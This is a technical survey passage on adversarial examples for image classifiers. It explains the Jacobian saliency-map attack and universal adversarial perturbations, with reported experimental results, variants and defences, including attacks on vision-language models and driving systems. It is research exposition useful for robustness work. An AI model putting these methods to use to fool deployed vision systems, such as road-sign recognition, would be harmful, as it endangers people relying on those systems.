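To check the map, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on an entirely black image, once with each digit as the target. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits, which suggested that the map finds pixels that matter for a class. Carlini and Wagner later repeated the test on their own network with stronger attacks, and none of the images looked like digits, so a network can evidently assign a label without a recognisable shape.

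### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

Very few single pixels satisfy both sign conditions. The attack therefore scores pairs, adding the derivatives of the two pixels before it applies the conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which neither pixel qualifies alone:

| Pixels brightened | Effect on target, $\alpha$ | Total effect on other classes, $\beta$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
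| First only | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second only | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel fails because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second because it slightly lowers the target class. Together they raise the target and lower the other classes, so the pair scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups of pixels could compensate for one another in the same way, but the number of combinations would grow quickly.

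To brighten an image towards the label $t$, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search, and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to 1, which is white.
4. Remove both from the search.

It stops when the network outputs $t$, when no pixels remain, or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps. The attacker sets this limit as a maximum percentage of pixels, which was 14.5% in the main experiment. Since each step changes two pixels, this allows

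$$\left\lfloor \frac{784 \times 14.5}{2 \times 100} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 56.84 \rfloor = 56$$

steps, or at most 112 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues describe this as a best-first search without backtracking. Once a pixel is white it stays white, even if later changes make it unnecessary, so the final set of pixels need not be the smallest one that works. The scores are also only approximate, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and the attack makes the largest change possible. Recomputing the Jacobian after each pair limits this error but doesn't remove it.

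Papernot and colleagues also tried smaller steps, but these increased the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner point out that full steps also avoid rounding, because pure black and pure white are both valid values in an 8-bit image. Most other attacks produce intermediate values that need to be rounded.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a LeNet that classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first used one example of each digit and set no limit on how many pixels the attack could change. The attack made the network misclassify each example as each of the other nine digits, 90 combinations in all, whether it brightened or darkened pixels.

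The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and aimed each image at all nine wrong labels. The attack only brightened pixels, and it succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, and each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics card. The success rates on the three sets were within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so whether the network had trained on an image made almost no difference.

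Darkening pixels was much less effective. It succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels also removes information the network needs to classify the image. It may also matter that an MNIST image is mostly black, so few of its pixels can get any darker.

Papernot and colleagues also tried two defences. Adding 18,000 attacked digits to the training data lowered the attack's success rate by 7.2% and increased the average number of changed pixels by 37.5%. The second defence was to detect attacked digits, which was easy because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger than in ordinary digits. They warned that this might not hold for other kinds of data.

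### Could people still read the digits?

To find out whether the altered images still looked like the original digits, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant looked at a few images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one.

| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
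| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | – | 71% |

The threshold of 14.29% is 112 of the 784 pixels, the most that the attack can change in 56 steps. Most people could therefore still read the digits from the main experiment, and the average successful attempt changed far fewer than 112 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study doesn't support that, because it asked participants to name the digit, not to say whether it had been altered. White specks on a black background are easy to see. Carlini and Wagner say that even their own l0 attack, which changes fewer pixels, visibly alters the images.

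In another part of the study, participants saw images whose pixels the attack had changed by different amounts. They named about 90% of the digits correctly when the pixels had changed by the full range, and did as well as on unaltered images when the change was at most 0.7. An attacker therefore has to choose between changing fewer pixels and making each change less noticeable.

### Which digits are hardest to change?

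The success rate depended on both the original digit and the target. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were the hardest and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest. This roughly fits an attack that can only add white, since it can add strokes to a thin digit but can't remove them from a full one. Papernot and colleagues instead attribute the differences to the network's confidence. Difficult combinations needed more changes to leave the original class, but after that they needed about as many as the others to reach the target.

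They summarise the difficulty of turning class $s$ into class $t$ in a measure called hardness:

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average share of pixels changed at success rate $\tau$. To estimate it, they ran the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and computed the area under the resulting curve.

Computing the hardness measure takes thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues also proposed a quicker measure for a single image, the adversarial distance. It is 1 minus the share of pixels that have a positive saliency score before the attack changes anything. In their experiments, they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels. A value close to 1 means that few pixels can help the attack, so the image should be hard to push towards the target. Averaged over each combination of digits, the adversarial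 distance showed much the same pattern as the hardness measure.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" suggested measuring a network's robustness by the smallest adversarial distance over many images and targets. However, this distance depends on how many pixels help the attack and ignores how much each one helps. An image with a single very influential pixel would be rated nearly safe, even if changing that pixel alone would change the label.

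### Logits or probabilities?

The output $F$ in the formulas could be the network's logits or the probabilities after the softmax. Papernot and colleagues used the logits, because the softmax produces extreme derivatives that made the saliency map less accurate.

Using probabilities instead of logits also changes what the score measures. Any change that raises the target's probability lowers the total of the others by the same amount, so $\beta_i = -\alpha_i$, the two sign conditions become one, and the score is $\alpha_i^2$. The attack then picks the pixels that raise the target's probability fastest. The example with two complementary pixels can only occur with logits, which can rise and fall independently.

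Other researchers have compared the two versions, with mixed results. Carlini and Wagner tested both without limiting the number of changes. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, did the same for each image's easiest target, the wrong label that took the fewest steps to reach. The table gives the average number of changed entries, counting each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 pixel separately.

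| Test | MNIST, logits | MNIST, probabilities | CIFAR-10, logits | CIFAR-10, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, random target | 56 | 45 | 58 | 110 |
| Carlini and Wagner, easiest target | 20 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, easiest target | 52.0 | 17.9 | 42.2 | 15.5 |

In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the attack worked slightly better with probabilities on MNIST and better with logits on CIFAR-10. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests, using probabilities required only about a third as many changes as using logits on both datasets. The two studies used different networks and possibly different code, so their results don't show which version is better in general.

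The two groups also disagree about defensive distillation, a training method intended to block such attacks. Distillation makes the logits so large that the softmax gives one class nearly all the probability, and the derivatives of the probabilities round to zero. Both groups found that the probability version of the attack almost always fails on networks trained this way.

Carlini and Wagner report that the logit version also fails, because it treats every class as equally important. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the change, even though the least likely class would still have almost no chance of becoming the label. Distillation magnifies such differences. Wiyatno and Xu, however, found that brightening pixels with the logit version succeeded on every image they tried from three data sets. They considered only the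 easiest target for each image, but that does not explain the disagreement, because Carlini and Wagner had no successes even with the easiest target.

### The cost of scoring pairs

The attack needs the full Jacobian, as DeepFool does, and must also score every remaining pair of pixels at each step. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels, from about 307,000 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels to about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries.

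Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, to compare it with their own, although Papernot and colleagues had seen no reason why it shouldn't work well on larger networks. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, which have 342 times as many entries as an MNIST digit and about 117,000 times as many pairs of entries. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take $2^{36}$ operations, or about 69 billion, which was too many even after they had made the CleverHans implementation 50 times faster. Scoring single entries would have been feasible, but they say that success then drops dramatically.

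Carlini and Wagner listed the saliency-map attack as failing on every ImageNet image because its search over pairs of pixels required too much computation. This doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers can resist changes to a few pixels. Their own l0 attack, which needs no search over pairs, succeeded on all the ImageNet images they tested.

### Attacks without a target

An attacker who only wants a wrong label would have to run the original attack once for every wrong class and keep the best result. Wiyatno and Xu proposed two ways to avoid this, one of which is a non-targeted attack that lowers the output for the correct class instead of raising the output for a target class. It swaps the two saliency maps, using the darkening map for the correct class to choose which pixels to brighten, and stops as soon as the label changes.

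Their maximal attack also lets the direction of change vary. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class, for both brightening and darkening, and makes the highest-scoring change. It records earlier changes so that it doesn't undo them.

The table gives the average number of entries the attacks changed when they used probabilities. Every attack succeeded on every image. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

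| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted brightening, easiest target | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Non-targeted brightening | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| Maximal | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

The non-targeted attack changed one to three more entries than the targeted one, but needed one run instead of nine. The maximal attack changed almost four fewer pixels on MNIST but no fewer on the other two data sets. The reduction was much larger with logits. On MNIST, the targeted attack then changed 52.0 pixels, the non-targeted attack 20.0 and the maximal attack 15.3.

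### Weighting the rival classes

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, tried to improve the score. They give the example of an image that a network assigns a probability of 0.5 for class 1, 0.49 for class 2, 0.01 for class 3 and 0 for every other class. An attacker who wants the network to choose class 2 only has to raise its probability above class 1's. But the original score gives every non-target class's logit the same weight, including those of classes whose probability is already 0.

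For example, suppose that brightening either of two pixels raises the logit of class 2 at a rate of 1. Brightening the first also lowers the logit of class 1 at a rate of 1, while brightening the second lowers the logit of class 4 at a rate of 3. The original scores are 1 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so the attack picks the second, although lowering the logit of class 4 achieves nothing.

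The weighted attack multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's probability. The scores become 0.5 and 0, and the attack picks the first pixel. Combey and colleagues justify the weights with the derivative of the target's log-probability, where $Z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $F_k$ its probability:

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

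If the first derivative on the right is positive and the weighted sum is negative, a small increase in $x_i$ raises the target's probability, which the original conditions don't guarantee. The left-hand side is the negative gradient of the usual training loss for label $t$, so the weighted attack uses some of the loss-gradient information that the original attack did not.

The Taylor attack also accounts for how much each pixel can brighten. A pixel already at 0.9 can brighten by only 0.1, but the original score weights its derivatives the same as those of a black pixel, which can brighten by 1. The Taylor attack multiplies each pixel's derivatives by $1 - x_i$, the most that the pixel can increase, which gives a first-order estimate of the effect of setting it to 1.

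Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks on every test image their networks classified correctly, with a limit of 56 steps. The averages include only successful attempts. The last column gives the time to attack 1,000 MNIST images one at a time, with all nine targets.

| Attack | MNIST success | Pixels changed | CIFAR-10 success | Entries changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 | 3,964 s |
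| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 | 3,092 s |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 | 2,797 s |

The new scores add almost no time to each step, so the time saved comes from needing fewer steps. Most of this saving disappears when the attacks process 1,000 images together, because each batch runs until its slowest image is finished. All three attacks then took about 250 seconds.

The original attack's 87.3% success rate is well below the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reported. Combey and colleagues attribute this to their more accurate LeNet, which classified 99.98% of the training images correctly, compared with 98.93% for the 2015 network. When they trained a less accurate LeNet, the original attack reached 96.7% and the two new ones more than 99.5%. The original attack's success rate therefore depends on the network, and the new attacks have a smaller advantage when the network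 is easier to attack.

They also applied the new scores to Wiyatno and Xu's attacks, using 1,000 images from GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

| Attack | Success | Entries changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted | 91.4% | 20.7 | 3,604 s |
| Non-targeted, weighted | 95.3% | 17.6 | 760 s |
| Non-targeted, Taylor | 96.9% | 15.9 | 660 s |
| Maximal | 98.4% | 19.0 | 7,470 s |
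| Maximal, weighted | 99.4% | 15.5 | 6,302 s |

The differences in time are harder to interpret than the rest, because changing three fewer entries cannot make an attack almost five times faster. No code was available for Wiyatno and Xu's attacks, so Combey and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which may account for part of the gap. All the new versions still score pairs, and Combey and colleagues say these attacks still require too much computation for large images.

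Sheatsley and colleagues found further evidence that the score was a weak part of the attack. They broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 192 attacks that minimise the l0 norm. On MNIST, they ranked these by the share of pixels each had to change to bring the network's accuracy below 1%. The saliency-map attack ranked about 30th, changing 17% of the pixels, while the best combination changed 10%. Replacing the saliency map with DeepFool's formula, or using no map, almost always gave a better attack. They had adapted the map to work without a target and changed one pixel at a time, so their ranking applies to the scoring rule more than to the complete attack of 2015.

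## How can one perturbation fool a classifier on most images?

DeepFool and the saliency-map attack compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that changes the label of most images, and found one for each of the six ImageNet networks they attacked. An attacker needs a network's gradients to compute such a perturbation, but can then add it to any new image.

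### Two constraints

A universal perturbation $v$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left(\text{label}(x+v) \neq \text{label}(x)\right) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of images, such as natural photographs. The number $\xi$ caps the size of the perturbation $v$, and $1 - \delta$ is the minimum share of images whose label must change. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, $v$ must change the label of at least 80% of images. The definition doesn't require the smallest $v$, so the task is closer to a fixed-budget attack than to a minimum-norm one.

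The usual measure of success is the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds $v$. Because the new label is compared with the network's old prediction rather than the correct label, the ratio can rise when a perturbation turns a wrong label into a right one. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Universal Adversarial Training* and report accuracy instead. The difference could matter for a network like CaffeNet, which mislabels more than 40% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

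### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and a set of sample images. For each image $x$, it does the following:

1. Add $v$ to the image. If the label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push, in the l2 norm, that takes $x + v$ across a decision boundary.
3. Add this push to $v$.
4. If $v$ is now larger than $\xi$, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest vector of the permitted size.

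The projection scales $v$ down to length $\xi$ under an l2 cap, and clips every entry to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$ under an l-infinity cap. After each pass through all the images, the algorithm computes the fooling ratio on them. It stops if the ratio has reached $1 - \delta$ and otherwise makes another pass.

Suppose two images each lie at an l2 distance of 1 from their own flat boundary, and the cap on the perturbation's l2 norm is 1.3. The normal, which is the direction straight to the boundary, is $(1, 0)$ for the first image and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the second. A perturbation reaches a boundary when its dot product with that boundary's normal is at least 1.

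The first image needs the push $(1, 0)$. That push also moves the second image 0.6 of the way to its own boundary, so DeepFool covers the remaining 0.4 with the push $0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32)$. The sum, $v = (1.24, 0.32)$, reaches both boundaries after a single pass, and its length is 1.28, just under the cap.

If the normals are instead $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, they are perpendicular, so the first push doesn't move the second image toward its boundary. The pushes add up to $(1, 1)$, which has length 1.41, and the projection shrinks this to $(0.919, 0.919)$. This falls short of both boundaries, so it fools the classifier on neither image. After every further pass, $v$ is still short of both boundaries. It settles near $(0.893, 0.945)$, even though $(1, 0)$ is within the cap and would be enough to fool the classifier on one of the two images.

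This is why the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, as Shafahi and colleagues note. If the fooling ratio never reaches the threshold, the loop never ends, so a user needs to limit the number of passes.

The algorithm looks for a sufficiently small universal perturbation, not the smallest, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say. In the first example, $(1, 0.5)$ reaches both boundaries with a length of only 1.12. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm's result as one of many possible solutions.

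The solution depends on the order of the images. Taking the second image first would have given $(1, 0.8)$ instead of $(1.24, 0.32)$. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images in five ways and got five perturbations with similar-looking patterns, but the cosine between any two was at most 0.1, so the vectors were almost perpendicular.

### Results on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They capped the perturbation's l-infinity norm at 10 in one experiment and its l2 norm at 2,000 in another, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each cap is about 4% of an average image's corresponding norm. They called the changes quasi-imperceptible and supported this with example pictures.

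The table gives the fooling ratios on the images used to compute the perturbation and on the validation images.

| Network | l2, computing set | l2, validation | l-infinity, computing set | l-infinity, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
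| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on those used to compute them, with a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points. Their size alone does not explain these results, because a random perturbation with an l2 length of 2,000 changed only 10% of the labels on CaffeNet.

A universal perturbation can be computed from a small set of images. With 500 images, one for every two classes, the perturbation computed for GoogLeNet changed the predicted labels of more than 30% of the validation images.

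The perturbations also transferred between networks. In the next table, each row is the network Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to compute the perturbation, and each column is the network they tested it on. Every perturbation had an l-infinity norm of at most 10.

| Computed on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
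| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Across the 30 pairs of different networks, the average fooling ratio is 52%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a perturbation from VGG-19 is likely to fool an unknown network on a new image. This is true for the networks in the table, where the perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every network. The conclusion doesn't extend to GoogLeNet, whose perturbation never changed more than 46.2% of the labels on another network.

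Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted, for each class, which new label most of its images received. On GoogLeNet, the classes fell into separate groups, and nearly all the images in each group moved to the same label. The algorithm did not target these "dominant" labels. The researchers suspected that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

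Finally, they tried to make VGG-F more robust by training it further on perturbed images. They computed ten universal perturbations and, for five epochs, added one of them to each training image with probability 0.5, scaling it to the smallest size that fooled the network. A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the ratio was 80.0%, and more rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

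### Faster ways to compute a universal perturbation

The original algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time, and the smallest push may not be the best one to add. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that Dai and Shu chose pushes similar in direction to the previous one, which sped up convergence and raised the fooling ratio by 9%.

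Shafahi and colleagues dropped DeepFool altogether and maximised the average loss over the sample images:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \leq \xi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\{L(x_i + v, y_i),\, \beta\}.$$

The constant $\beta$ caps the loss on each image so that no single image dominates the average. The usual training loss has no upper limit, so without $\beta$ a perturbation could score well by making the network extremely wrong about one image. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 100 on one image and 0 on nine others, while another gives a loss of 5 on all ten. Without the cap, the first has the higher average, 10 compared with 5. With $\beta = 9$, the value that Shafahi and colleagues used on Inception v3, the first average falls to 0.9 and the second stays at 5.

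Their algorithm computes the gradient of this loss on a small batch of images, takes one step, projects $v$ back under the cap, then repeats with the next batch. They compared it with the original algorithm on the same 5,000 images, running each for ten passes with an l-infinity cap of 10. On GoogLeNet, the original algorithm reduced validation accuracy from 69.7% to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, and the gradient method reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG-16, the original algorithm reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds, and the gradient method reduced it to 22.5% in 953 seconds. The original algorithm might have done better with more passes, but it was already 6 to 20 times slower.

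Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, also used batches but replaced the training loss with a difference between logits. Their method minimises the average of

$$\max\left\{Z_y(x+v) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x+v),\; -\kappa\right\},$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. Once another class leads by $\kappa$, pushing that image further brings no benefit, so the optimiser concentrates on the images that still have their correct label.

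Other researchers trained a second network to generate universal perturbations. In Hayes and Danezis's version, as Chaubey and colleagues describe it, the generator turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. They scale it to fit under the cap, add it to an image and feed the result to the classifier. Training adjusts only the generator. After training, each new set of random numbers gives another universal perturbation. Mopuri and colleagues' version, NAG, adds a second loss term that rewards differences between the perturbations, because otherwise the generator could learn to produce the same one every time.

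All these methods need images like those the classifier was trained on, and an attacker may not have any. Fast Feature Fool, the first method to do without them, looks for a perturbation that makes the units in every layer of the network respond as strongly as possible. A later method, AAA, starts from noise and alters it until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. It repeats this for other classes and trains a generator on the resulting images. Zhang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet training images with photographs from COCO, a collection made for object detection.

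The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists the fooling ratios for these methods, usually with an l-infinity cap of 10. The original algorithm reached its 93.3% ratio on CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet.

| Method | Images used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ImageNet | 93.3% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| NAG | ImageNet | 96.4% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
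| Batches with logit loss | ImageNet | 96.2% | 88.9% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 80.9% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | – |
| AAA | synthetic | 89.0% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Batches with logit loss | COCO | 89.9% | 76.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |

The direct gradient method needs no generator and beats NAG on three of the five networks. With COCO photographs, it nearly matches the original algorithm on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 and clearly beats it on the two VGG networks. An attacker who knows the network's weights therefore gains little from also having its training data.

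The COCO perturbations were also targeted. Those aimed at "sea lion" produced that label on 50% to 83% of the images, depending on the network. On networks other than the one used to compute them, they still changed 35% to 83% of the labels. However, the rate of "sea lion" labels was below 2% except between VGG-16 and VGG-19, where it was 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. The targeted effect therefore seems to transfer only between closely related networks.

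Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, made the attacker's task harder during the computation so that the result would work more widely. Their method solves

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \leq \xi} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^* + v, y_i),$$

where $\theta_i^*$ and $x_i^*$ are slightly altered versions of the network's weights and the image, chosen to make the loss without $v$ as low as possible. Before each update of $v$, the method adjusts the weights on a batch of images and then adjusts the images. The permitted alterations start small and grow as the computation proceeds. The idea is that a perturbation which works on many slightly different networks should also work on networks the attacker has never seen.

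They also ran the original algorithm again with the same cap. The table sets their fooling ratios beside the published ones.

| Network | Original, published | Original, rerun | Original, 500 images | 2025 method | 2025 method, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.3% | 84.3% | 48.7% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 93.3% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 26.7% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
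| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 26.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 57.4% | 18.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

The rerun's ratios for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 were much lower than those in the 2016 paper. With 500 images, it changed only 15.9% of the labels on GoogLeNet, about half the original figure. Yechao Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Different pretrained weights could explain some of it, and so could a different number of passes, since the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge. Whatever the cause, the published ratios depend on more than the cap and the number of images.

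The 2025 method does far better with little data, and with 500 images it changes at least 83.9% of the labels on every network. It is slower, taking 2 hours and 21 minutes on VGG-16 compared with 28 minutes for ordinary gradient ascent, but an attacker has to compute the perturbation only once. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients, which it describes as seldom explored for universal attacks.

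### Training against universal perturbations

The 2016 retraining of VGG-F, like the early training on DeepFool's images, used perturbations computed in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue in their survey that the network therefore mainly learned to withstand those particular patterns. Computing a new universal perturbation after every change to the weights could address this, but each one can take many iterations.

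Shafahi and colleagues found a cheaper solution to the same problem, which they wrote as

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\|_p \leq \xi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_w(x_i + v, y_i),$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights. They keep a single perturbation throughout training. For each batch of images, they take one step that lowers the loss by changing the weights and one that raises it by changing $v$. This only doubles the cost of ordinary training. A still cheaper version computes both gradients at once and adds almost nothing to the cost.

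They tested these methods on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity cap of 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. After training, they computed a new universal perturbation for each network.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Fast gradient sign, per image | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, per image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
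| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

A network that withstands every perturbation of a given size also withstands every universal perturbation of that size, so the good result for PGD training is expected. But PGD training took about four times as much computation as universal training and lost more accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker who must use the same perturbation on every image has fewer options, which should make the defender's task easier. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) found that adversarial training was more effective against universal perturbations than against those made for a single image. Its method computes new perturbations throughout training, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues estimates that this takes 20 times as much computation as ordinary training.

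On ImageNet, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under a universal perturbation capped at size 10 from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that uses less compute reached 28.3% under the perturbation and 48.4% on unaltered images. Shafahi and colleagues could not compare these results with per-image adversarial training, because at the time no ImageNet network could withstand per-image perturbations of that size.

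The protection was also uneven, because a universal perturbation affects some classes more than others. According to the 2021 survey, Benz and colleagues later used a separate perturbation for each class during training, which made networks considerably more robust and spread the gain more evenly across classes.

Another kind of defence tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Yechao Zhang and colleagues tested their attack against three such defences and averaged the fooling ratios over five networks. JPEG compression left the ratio at 80.1%, a network trained to clean images reduced it to 50.9%, and DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, reduced it to 39.7%. Cleaning can change the label of even an unattacked image, so some of that 39.7% may come from the defence itself.

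Results like these can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The attack in these tests took no account of the cleaning step, and Shafahi and colleagues warn that attackers who know about such a step can easily get around it, at least with perturbations made for a single image.

### Universal perturbations on current vision models

Most of the fooling ratios above come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another through a mechanism called attention. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites recent studies showing that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limitations on transformers.

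Yechao Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction, computing perturbations on four transformers and applying them to the five convolutional networks. Their method changed between 39.5% and 54.6% of the labels on average, depending on the transformer, compared with 30% to 41% for ordinary gradient ascent. An attacker with access only to a transformer can therefore still fool a convolutional network on many images, but on far fewer than with direct access to it.

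A fixed pattern can also fool transformers when attackers design it for them. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested visible patches on photographs of people and counted how often the model no longer recognised a person. The success rate was 99.97% on one transformer, 66% on another, and 40% on a version of the second model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, so the training data seems to make a difference. These rates are not comparable with the fooling ratios above, because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount.

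Researchers have also found universal perturbations for models that combine images and text. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) found them for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and showed that larger vision-language models that reuse CLIP's image encoder are also vulnerable. *LAMP* (2026) computes universal perturbations for models that take several images at once. Its attack succeeded 70% of the time against one defence, compared with 56% for an earlier method, and 69% of the time against a second defence.

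*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that universal attacks have spread to object detection and to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, but that nobody had evaluated them against driving systems built on vision-language models. Transfer between models would matter a great deal there, because someone who puts a patch on a road sign can't know which model a passing car uses. The paper also describes universality as a fundamental property of adversarial examples, not a product of particular architectures. The evidence supports this in the sense that researchers have found universal perturbations for convolutional networks, transformers and vision-language models. But the perturbations still depend on the architecture, and usually work much better on the network used to compute them than on others.

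## Why do universal perturbations exist?

A universal perturbation has to move thousands of images across different parts of the decision boundary. Whether a small perturbation can do this depends partly on how those parts lie relative to one another.

### Boundaries that face the same way

Take two images, each at distance 1 from its own flat boundary. The shortest perturbation $v$ that reaches both boundaries points midway between their normals, and its length depends only on the cosine $c$ of the angle between the normals:

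$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + c}}.$$

| Cosine between the normals | Shortest common perturbation |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 2.236 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 1.414 |
| 0.6 | 1.118 |
| 1 (parallel) | 1 |

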